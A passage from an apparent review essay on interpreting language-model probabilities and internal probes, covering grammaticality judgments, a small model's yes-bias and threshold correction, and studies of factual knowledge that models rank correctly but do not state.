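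Hu and colleagues also found that people had pressed one of two keys, whereas the models had answered freely. When the models were given the human instructions, three of the four lost their bias towards yes. The two older models still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people. Some of the human "errors" were probably differences of opinion, since 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had counted as ungrammatical. So Dentella's method no longer supported the original conclusion when it was applied to newer models with the human instructions.

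### What a sentence's probability mixes together

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) then tested the probability method itself in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences and four altered versions of each, then measured how much each alteration lowered the sentence's probability in eight models. They argued that if probability tracks grammar, the ungrammatical versions should stand out.

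| John was craving a glass of … | Type of change | Compared with the ungrammatical version |
|---|---|---|
| cold beer | less common phrase | more probable in all eight models |
| water cold | ungrammatical | – |
| cold tears | odd thing to want | no significant difference in seven models, less probable in one |
| cold laptops | meaning doesn't fit | less probable in all eight models |

All three kinds of violation lowered the probability, but grammatical nonsense lowered it most. Leivada and colleagues compare inferring bad grammar from low probability to disliking a dish and concluding that it has too much salt, when the cause might be too much oregano. An experiment that varies only the grammar can't reveal this mistake.

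Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept that probability and grammaticality are different things and explain how they are related. In their account, a writer starts with a message m and either expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

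If errors are rare and the two sentences in a pair express the same message, this gives approximately:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the chance of an error, and A is a roughly constant correction for the number of possible errors and for similar messages. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the drop in probability caused by the error. The message doesn't cancel when the sentences are unrelated. Suppose an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, but its message is a million times more common than that of some grammatical sentence. The ungrammatical sentence will still be 1,000 times more probable. GPT-2, for example, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

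Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and larger differences in probability went with larger differences in people's ratings. When they pooled the English sentences across pairs, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones with an AUC of at most 0.75. Within pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. The other 20% could reflect badly matched pairs or rules the models had not learned, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

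Length and word frequency also affect the pooled result. A long sentence has a low probability because each extra word multiplies in another number below 1, and a rare word lowers the total whatever the grammar. One correction, SLOR, subtracts each word's general log frequency and averages over the N words:

SLOR = (1/N) Σ [log P(wₙ | earlier words) − log P(wₙ)]

Such corrections help somewhat. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a study in which a neural network's probabilities correlated reasonably well with people's ratings (r = 0.53) only after correction. But SLOR doesn't remove the effect of plausibility, which is the difference between "cold water" and "cold laptops".

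Leivada's results therefore fit Hu's account, in which "a glass of laptops" is a very improbable message. They show that nobody can tell from a low probability alone what caused it. This doesn't undermine an experiment in which the researchers know the cause because they broke one rule and kept everything else the same.

However, success on such a pair may not require much grammar. A model could assign "cold water" a higher probability than "water cold" simply because "cold water" is a common phrase. Pairs like the one about the keys are better evidence, because their neighbouring words favour the wrong verb.

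### Testing current models

Hu and colleagues have argued that asking models about grammar systematically underestimates their grammatical competence, since a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could follow every rule and still fail the test. This was a strong argument about the models of 2023, but Song's results suggest that it no longer applies to large ones, which did better when asked than when measured by sentence probability. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly rated all the English sentences on two difficult constructions and 83% of those on a third, in which a question draws on both halves of a sentence ("What did Mary buy and John sell?"). In Norwegian, it correctly rated only 29% of the sentences on that third construction, so good judgments in English don't guarantee good judgments in other languages.

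Asking is also the only one of the two tests that outsiders can run in full on most commercial models. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their word probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also removed the option to look up the probability of any chosen word in another of its models. Song and colleagues used only open models for the same reason. A correct answer from a closed model shows that it can judge the sentence, but is much weaker evidence that the model relies on the same knowledge when it writes, because the two measures agreed only weakly in open models.

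Researchers can partly work around this by having a closed model continue "The keys to the cabinet" a thousand times and counting how often it writes "are" and "is". But this works only for common continuations. DistilGPT2 gave the whole correct sentence a probability of about five in a billion billion, which is too small to estimate by sampling in practice. With a chat model, the request to continue the sentence is also a prompt, so some task demands remain.

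## A model that answers yes to every question

In the grammar tests, models' answers and probabilities often disagreed, but both usually carried some information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied a model whose answers carried none. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model with 600 million weights, whether a possible conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid and half contained an error, but the model said yes to all of them.

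### From the answer to the probe

The researchers used 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out on 20 topics. Each of the 600 arguments had a valid conclusion and a corrupted copy with one change of meaning. Most changes turned a claim into its opposite. A few swapped two things. For example, the module built successfully and the application passed its tests, instead of the other way round.

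Reversing the order in which the question offered "yes" and "no" made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, so that every correct answer switched, accuracy fell to 38%. The model now answered "no" 40 times, but 32 of those answers were for corrupted conclusions, where "yes" had become correct. It seems to have ignored the negation and responded weakly to the errors.

The model's answer margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", was usually higher for valid conclusions than for corrupted ones (AUC 0.887), even though an accuracy of exactly 50% suggests that the model can't tell them apart. A probe trained on the hidden activations reached an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, always on a logical pattern that it had not seen in training. The margin, which researchers can calculate from the model's output scores alone, achieved about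 five sixths of the probe's improvement in AUC over guessing (0.5).

These figures overstate how well the model reasons, because a corrupted conclusion may sound odd on its own. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817 overall and 0.933 on negated conclusions. Better evidence comes from 46 corrupted conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, since the correct and corrupted versions use the same words. On these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

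### A threshold in the wrong place

The model answers yes whenever the margin is above zero. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and all 1,200 margins were positive. If margins follow a normal curve, only about two in a million would be negative. The model's criterion is therefore extremely lax, the opposite of GY's on his blind side. Reducing the margin to a single word loses the information about validity.

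Villuri and colleagues corrected this by changing the threshold for answering yes. They chose a new threshold using 29 of the patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The new threshold was about 2.93, so the corrected answer is yes only if the model gives "yes" more than about 19 times the probability of "no" (e^2.93 ≈ 19). Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

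Signal detection theory predicts roughly this result. If the evidence varies normally and equally for valid and corrupted conclusions, then:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

best possible accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

An AUC of 0.887 gives a d′ of about 1.71 and a best accuracy of about 80%, so the new threshold is nearly as accurate as any threshold on the margin can be.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, apparently for the same reason. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). The examples mostly moved the threshold, though they also reordered some conclusions (the margins before and after had a rank correlation of 0.79). Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added information.

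Qwen3-0.6B's tendency to answer yes predates its chat training, which rewards agreeable answers. The base version answered yes nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, an effect that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts at around 10%, citing earlier research.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) had already used this repair. The paper found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, close to its end or common in the training text. With one prompt for classifying reviews as positive or negative, GPT-3 called too many of them positive, and requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 for a positive answer gave 94% accuracy. Its general method was to replace the review with "N/A", see which answer the model preferred, and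 correct for that preference. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks, but Qwen3-0.6B reached only 55.9% with it, because different meaningless inputs gave very different estimates of the offset. Villuri and colleagues add the comparison with a probe, which shows how much of the information inside the model a new threshold can recover.

The offset also depends on the question's wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), reaching chance beyond about two standard deviations from zero. The margin's AUC varied much less. A threshold fitted to one phrasing can therefore fail on another. When the offsets differed by two standard deviations, a threshold carried over this way was only 63–75% accurate.

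### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are at chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to separate three possible causes.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | high | high | a new threshold |
| Readout misses the verdict | about 0.5 | high | access to the activations |
| No verdict there | low | low | nothing that only reads the model |

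The readout, the final step, turns activations into scores for the possible answers. It can miss a verdict if its weights ignore the difference between valid and corrupted conclusions. This was a minor problem at 0.6B, where the two kinds of conclusion were 75% as far apart along the readout's direction as along the probe's.

The researchers built a maze task to test whether their method would report a verdict where there was none. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to answer whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone could not reveal whether it was correct. A probe given only the position scored 0.500, as expected.

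Qwen3-0.6B again answered yes every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's advantage on these shorter paths was larger than in the logic task, so a wrong threshold explains less of the failure. However, a low probe score is weaker evidence than a high one. These probes were linear and read one layer at one position in the text, so they could miss a verdict the model stores in another form.

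### Larger models

| Logic task | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice between yes and no | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

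In the model with 8 billion weights, the probe has almost no advantage left. The model's free answers were still worse than those of the 4B model, because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither "yes" nor "no". Of the rest, 93.7% were correct. Following the answer format is a task demand, which the forced choice removes.

The small remaining advantage may still be useful. A probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong. Other researchers have measured a much larger relative gap of 40% between internal and output scores on factual questions.

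### Reversed verdicts

Some failures don't fit the three diagnoses. In 30 further combinations, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A new threshold can't fix this because it leaves the ranking unchanged, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. Swapping the meanings of the two letters would give an AUC of 0.97. The model could evidently tell which conclusions followed but matched its answers to the wrong letters.

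In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found reversals with the ordinary answer words "True" and "False", and argues that a misplaced threshold is not a general explanation for such gaps. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, probes separated true from false statements perfectly, but both models nearly always answered "False". The margin's d′ was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus (an AUC of about 0.27). Fine-tuning on example conversations raised the two values to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest the test could measure.

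The base models may have checked whether the city belonged to the country and ignored the "not". A probe Laubrock trained on simple statements made the same mistake with negated ones. Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned Apertus into the base model, halfway through the network and only at the words after the statement. This raised the base model's d′ from −0.87 to 4.15. Because the intervention changed the answers, it is better evidence than a probe of where the base model goes wrong.

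The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 didn't have this problem and judged the negated statements perfectly. Like Laubrock's experiments, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports a below-chance margin, in this case for language models that judge other models' answers. It concludes that reading the activations helps when the error enters at the output stage.

### Causal questions with yes/no answers

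Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a larger gap that did not shrink in larger models. They asked 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. In nine models with up to 72 billion weights, probes recovered the direction of cause and effect at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' yes/no answers were right 35–52.5% of the time. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, one in each direction, it was almost always right. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal direction but fail to express it in a yes or no.

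A wrong threshold could explain why two of the nine models answered yes to every question. It can't fully explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered yes 70% of the time and was right 50% of the time. If its margin had ranked these questions as well as Qwen3-0.6B's margin ranked the logical conclusions, it would still have answered about 73% of them correctly with a threshold that produced 70% yes answers. So its readout probably missed much of the verdict, or the probe overestimated what was there. Ding and Zhang don't report the margin's AUC, which would help decide between these explanations.

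Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincided with the format of the question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the format. They therefore wrote stricter items that separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. The probe and Qwen2.5-14B's own answers were both perfect on these items, so there was no gap between them to explain. This may be because common sense did not conflict with the right answers. The main result is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't establish that large models represent the right answer and can't give it.

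### Surface features in open-ended answers

Most claims that models contain information their answers don't show come from a different kind of experiment, in which the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues tried this by having the models write the conclusions to their logic problems. They then compared the probe with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible text, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete. For the 4B model, with two stronger language models judging correctness, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the errors were visible in the text.

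The labels can also create a false signal. When the researchers graded answers by matching keywords, the probe reached 0.856 even on new logical patterns, but the text features reached 0.870. A keyword score depends partly on the answer's wording, so any representation of that wording will help predict the score.

Other researchers have found similar baselines hard to beat. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the length of an answer alone often detects false answers as well as more elaborate methods do, because false answers tend to be longer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. Laubrock found that word frequencies separated AI-written from human-written texts at least as well as probes did.

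But surface features don't explain every probe's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were correct. Adding hidden activations to text length and model confidence raised the AUC from 0.731 to 0.797. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted what capability a request called for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, they were right 79% of the time, versus about 62% for text-only classifiers. A probe's score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how well the visible text and the answer margin predict the same thing.

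### Moving a threshold from inside

Villuri and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights on artificial tasks in English. They moved the threshold by correcting the model's scores or adding examples to the prompt. They never changed the activations directly, so their experiments don't show what inside the model sets the offset.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did intervene in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, though on a different task. They asked 44 open models whether to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 said yes too rarely. Of two versions of the same 24-billion-weight Mistral model, one said yes too often and the other too rarely, so size alone doesn't set the criterion.

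The researchers then added a steering vector to the activations of four models and trained an unsteered copy of each to imitate the steered one. The criterion moved towards acting in all four copies, with no significant change in sensitivity. The AUC on five other benchmarks stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. This is causal evidence that a model's threshold can move separately from its ability to tell cases apart. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word did as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons, so the results don't show that the repair needs internal access. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and usually fell or stayed about the same where it had been too ready, so researchers have to measure the threshold before deciding which way to move it.

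## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not say

Researchers can move the threshold of a model that answers yes to everything, but an open question, such as who wrote a particular book, has no single threshold to move. The model names one author out of thousands, and if the name is wrong, we can't tell whether the right one was a close second or the model had no information about the book. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models contain more facts than their outputs express, which required a measure of knowledge that could be applied in the same way to a model's outputs and its hidden activations.

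### Ranking the answers to one question

Their measure, K, starts from a score, which is any rule that uses the model to give each possible answer a number. They list the correct answers to a question, including different phrasings, and a set of plausible wrong ones. Then they pair every correct answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score / all pairs

This is almost an AUC for one question, except that a tie counts as a failure. A K of 1 means perfect knowledge of the answer according to that score.

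An external score can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

The study compared three external scores with one internal score. The first external score, generation probability, is the probability that the model writes the answer when asked the question. The second is a length-normalised version, which takes the nth root of this probability for an answer of n tokens so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The third is the probability the model gives to "correct" when it is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe.

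One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, gave these scores:

| Answer | Generation probability | Length-normalised | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
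| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

The two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranked "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but put "Volvo Buses" last. Normalising for length also moved "BMW Group" above "Volvo". When the researchers asked about each answer directly, "Volvo Buses" ranked above three wrong answers and tied with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranked above two. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

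K does not reflect how large the score differences are. The probe scored "Volvo" only just above "BMW Group", and it rated every answer as more likely wrong than right. A perfect K on this question is also weak evidence of knowledge about buses, because a rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would get all eight pairs right too. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the full reference answer, but this one stayed in because it contains only half of "Volvo Buses".

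### The gap between the probe and the outputs

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions for each of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each question has only one answer, which is hard to guess. For every question, the researchers took the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token, and then sampled 1,000 more according to the model's probabilities. They added the reference answer if it wasn't among these, as was the case for 64% of questions. Another language model decided which answers were correct. The researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand and estimated that it was right more than 99% of the time overall, though about 9% of the manufacturers it accepted were wrong.

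They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that shared no people, products or works with the test questions, so it couldn't learn facts that would help in the test. Classifiers given only the text of the questions and answers performed at chance. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing the correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave under more random sampling. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise questions too hard for the model, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

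The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its lead over the best external score averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B and 200 sampled answers per question, the lead was 12.5%.

These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.57 is a gap of 14%. Since K can't exceed 1, a gap of 57% on any one kind of question means the best external score ranked at most 64% of the pairs correctly, and a random order would get about 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always gave the best external score. Llama's gap was small largely because this method worked well for Llama. The probe's lead over the other two external scores was much larger. The amount of "hidden" knowledge in a model therefore depends heavily on how well it responds to one prompt.

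### True answers that the models never gave

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no phrasing of the correct answer appeared and the true answer had a generation probability below 0.01.

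Luck probably explains few of these cases with many candidates. The spouse questions averaged more than 200 candidates each, so a random order would seldom put the true one first. Luck matters more for questions with few candidates, like the one about the Volvo, which had six.

It is surprising that the probe ranked these answers first. Their low generation probability was expected, because the researchers collected the wrong answers by sampling what the model tends to write and added the true answer when the model hadn't written it. The probe also reads the activations after the model has processed the name, whereas generation requires the model to produce the name from the question alone. This difference resembles the one between recognition and recall in people, who often recognise a name they couldn't bring to mind. The 9% figure compares the probe with generation, so it shows that the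 models could recognise answers they didn't recall, but not that the recognition was hidden, since a model might also rate the true answer highest when asked about each candidate.

A probe that can distinguish true answers from false ones should help to choose among a model's samples. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 answers to each question.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
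|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

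The probe improved on ordinary answers by an average of 2.5 percentage points (12% in relative terms), and on the answers with the highest generation probability by 1.4 points. For about a fifth of the questions, the probe chose a wrong answer even though the samples included a correct one. The larger improvement, to 32.0%, requires someone who already knows the correct answer to add it to the list.

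Gemma had the largest gap in K and gained the least from the probe. This is possible because a high K doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked answer is correct. If a true answer outranks 90% of 200 wrong ones, K is 0.9, but 20 wrong answers still rank above it.

### How much the outputs contain

K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score does not change K. Therefore a misplaced threshold, like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B answer yes to everything, can't produce the gap. But K is still affected by biases toward particular answers. A common name such as BMW may have a high probability after many questions about manufacturers, and none of the three external scores corrects for this.

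The comparison also gave the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores involved no training. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters with GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion weights. After they fine-tuned the model on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than a probe of the original model by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on true-or-false statements, but less accurate by 1.7 points on a set of yes/no questions. Fine-tuning changes the model, so these results don't measure what its original outputs expressed. They do show that it is unsurprising for a trained probe to beat an untrained output by a few points.

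A fairer test would train a classifier on the output scores themselves. The definition of hidden knowledge seems to require this, since it says that the internal score must beat every external one. Taken literally, that condition is very hard to meet. A model's last step multiplies its final activations h, a list of a few thousand numbers, by a fixed matrix W to get the token scores z, a list of tens of thousands or more:

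z = W h

Because z is so much longer than h, different activations normally give different scores, and anyone with the whole of z could work back to h. A linear probe that multiplies h by weights w could then be rewritten with other weights, v, that apply to the token scores:

w · h = v · z

So no linear probe of these final activations can beat every external score. The probes in the experiment read whichever layer worked best, but performance fell only slightly in the last layers. Someone with the full list of token scores after each answer and enough labelled examples could therefore probably get most of the probes' advantage. The experiment shows only that three untrained scores did not reveal the knowledge.

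A short list of token scores can reveal more than a model's answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of coloured shapes to three models that process both images and text, and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" revealed little beyond what affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. But from a longer list of the highest token scores, probes could also identify the sphere's material and size, which weren't part of the question. In some cases these scores revealed as much as projections of the activations from all the layers. The task was very different from recalling facts, but a similar probe would be a natural fourth external score to try on the Volvo question.

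### What truthfulness probes track

A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may not have learned to detect truth. Liu and colleagues examined cases where a probe disagreed with a model's answer. In one example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe favoured "no". Some researchers had described such cases as lying. If that description were accurate, the probe would usually be confident and right when the model was confident and wrong.

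Confident disagreements between the probe and the model's answers were rare in two of the three sets of questions. More often, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, so the probe was better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. K would count a narrow win for the probe in these cases as much as a confident one. In other cases, the probe did better on some questions and the model's answers did better on others. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the answers were right on 84.1% of science questions and the probe on 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so the outputs must have contained information that the probe missed. Confident disagreements were common only for the true-or-false statements, on which GPT-J's answers were 50.4% correct, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt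 would probably have changed that result.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More than They Show*, found that probes trained on one kind of question mostly fail on others, which suggests that they don't detect truth in general. The probes worked best on activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, this gave an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.75 for the best output score. The probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. On other tasks, they did no better than output scores. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several separate notions of truth. The results are equally compatible with probes that learn what correct answers to a certain kind of question tend to have in common. Gekhman's probe was trained and tested on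 the same four kinds of question, so its success doesn't count against either view.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the result is true. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 statements about people and things, and divided the wrong answers into two types. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association, since Obama lived there. A model that gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston has nothing to draw on. To separate the two types, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the predictions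 changed more than they did for the average correct answer.

| AUC for telling errors from correct answers, Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For errors without an association, the subject's page views worked nearly as well as the probe. For associated errors, page views and probability were useless, and the probe was weak but still above chance. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to refuse statements of the unassociated kind. It refused 82% of new ones, 28% of statements with associated errors, and 29.5% of statements it had completed correctly, so its refusals didn't separate associated errors from correct answers.

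This objection applies less to K than to most truthfulness probes. All the candidates in a K comparison answer the same question, so the subject's fame is constant and can't explain the ranking. But how strongly the subject is associated with each answer could still explain it. A score that measured only this association would often rank the true answer first, but would fail on cases like Obama and Chicago.

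*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the signal is specific to the model being probed. The researchers trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes of a different model's activations usually predicted this about as well as probes of the model's own. However, on factual questions the models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that predicted one model's success would often predict the other's too. On questions where two models differed, probes of a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The results were similar when the researchers added Qwen3-32B. Some information about recall does seem to be specific to each model, but it accounts for little of a typical probe's success. Because the probes had no access to the answers, they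 tested whether the model would be right, not which answer it favoured.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions, such as those about the future or matters of opinion, have no answer for a model to recall. The right response is often to say so. A 2026 experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones. A linear probe halfway through the network told the two kinds apart with 97.4% accuracy, averaged across the two kinds, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

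This looks like a large gap between what the model represents and what it does. But the model also declined to answer about 27% of the answerable questions. If we treat an unanswerable question as the signal and declining as a yes, d′ is about −0.1, so whether the model declined had almost nothing to do with whether the question had an answer. The model's criterion therefore isn't the main problem.

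The model may decline when it fails to recall a fact, which happens with obscure trivia, and respond freely to a question about the meaning of life because there is no fact to recall. The activations fit this explanation, since the unanswerable questions that the model answered were slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end than those it declined. However, the answerable questions came from existing trivia sets and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the probe could have separated many of them by wording alone. The experiment had no text-only classifier for comparison. It also didn't alter the activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

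### Right answers among the likely words

Researchers can also look for unspoken answers without a probe. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the correct answer was among the k tokens a model ranked most likely. A model asked for the capital of Washington state might say "Seattle" but still give "Olympia" a high probability. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B's top token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time. The paper's text reports a match among the top five tokens 57.9% of the time, but its detailed results range from 36.9% to 48.3%, depending on how well known the subject was.

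Both sets of figures are probably too high, because a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Washington" would match "Wellington". Qwen2-1.5B answered only 1.2% of the questions about the best-known subjects correctly but had a match among its top 100 tokens for 75.3% of them. Comparing each list of tokens with the answer to a different question would show how many matches are accidental, but Tao and colleagues do not report this baseline.

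In their second experiment, the researchers blocked the response "unsure", which the prompt had told the models to give if they didn't know, so the models had to continue with the next most likely word. For the best-known subjects, this raised the share of correct answers from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B. Most of the other models improved less. Like the cautious observer of flashes, the models revealed some knowledge when they could no longer decline to answer, but far less than the lists of likely tokens suggested.

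In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied questions for which a model's final output ranked another word above the correct answer. They looked for the first token of the correct answer in the middle layers of eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They counted an answer as readable if its first token scored above up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind. With a trained probe, they could read 27–31% of the missed answers, depending on the model, compared with 10–15% for a control probe with random labels. Two other methods of reading the activations gave 23–43%.

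All three methods found the answer readable in only 10–16% of failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 13.4%, compared with about 5% expected from unrelated methods with the same individual rates. The methods were therefore detecting something in common, but a claim that a model contains a particular fact depends a good deal on the method used.

Readable answers were also no closer to being output. Ruscio and Thompson raised the final support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. The correct token then ranked first in 83–92% of all failures, but it did so somewhat less often when the answer was readable than when it was unreadable and had started equally far behind. The full answer was correct in only 30–38% of failures. These corrections don't show that the model knew the answer, because the researchers had to know it themselves to make the change.

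The experiment also tested whether common words outrank the correct word only because they are common. The models' average state favoured the wrong word in 67–82% of failures, and it tended to favour frequent words. But removing the direction associated with frequency put the correct token first in only 1.7–5.4% of cases. Correcting Gekhman's external scores for the popularity of each name might therefore help less than expected.

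### Facts that need the right context

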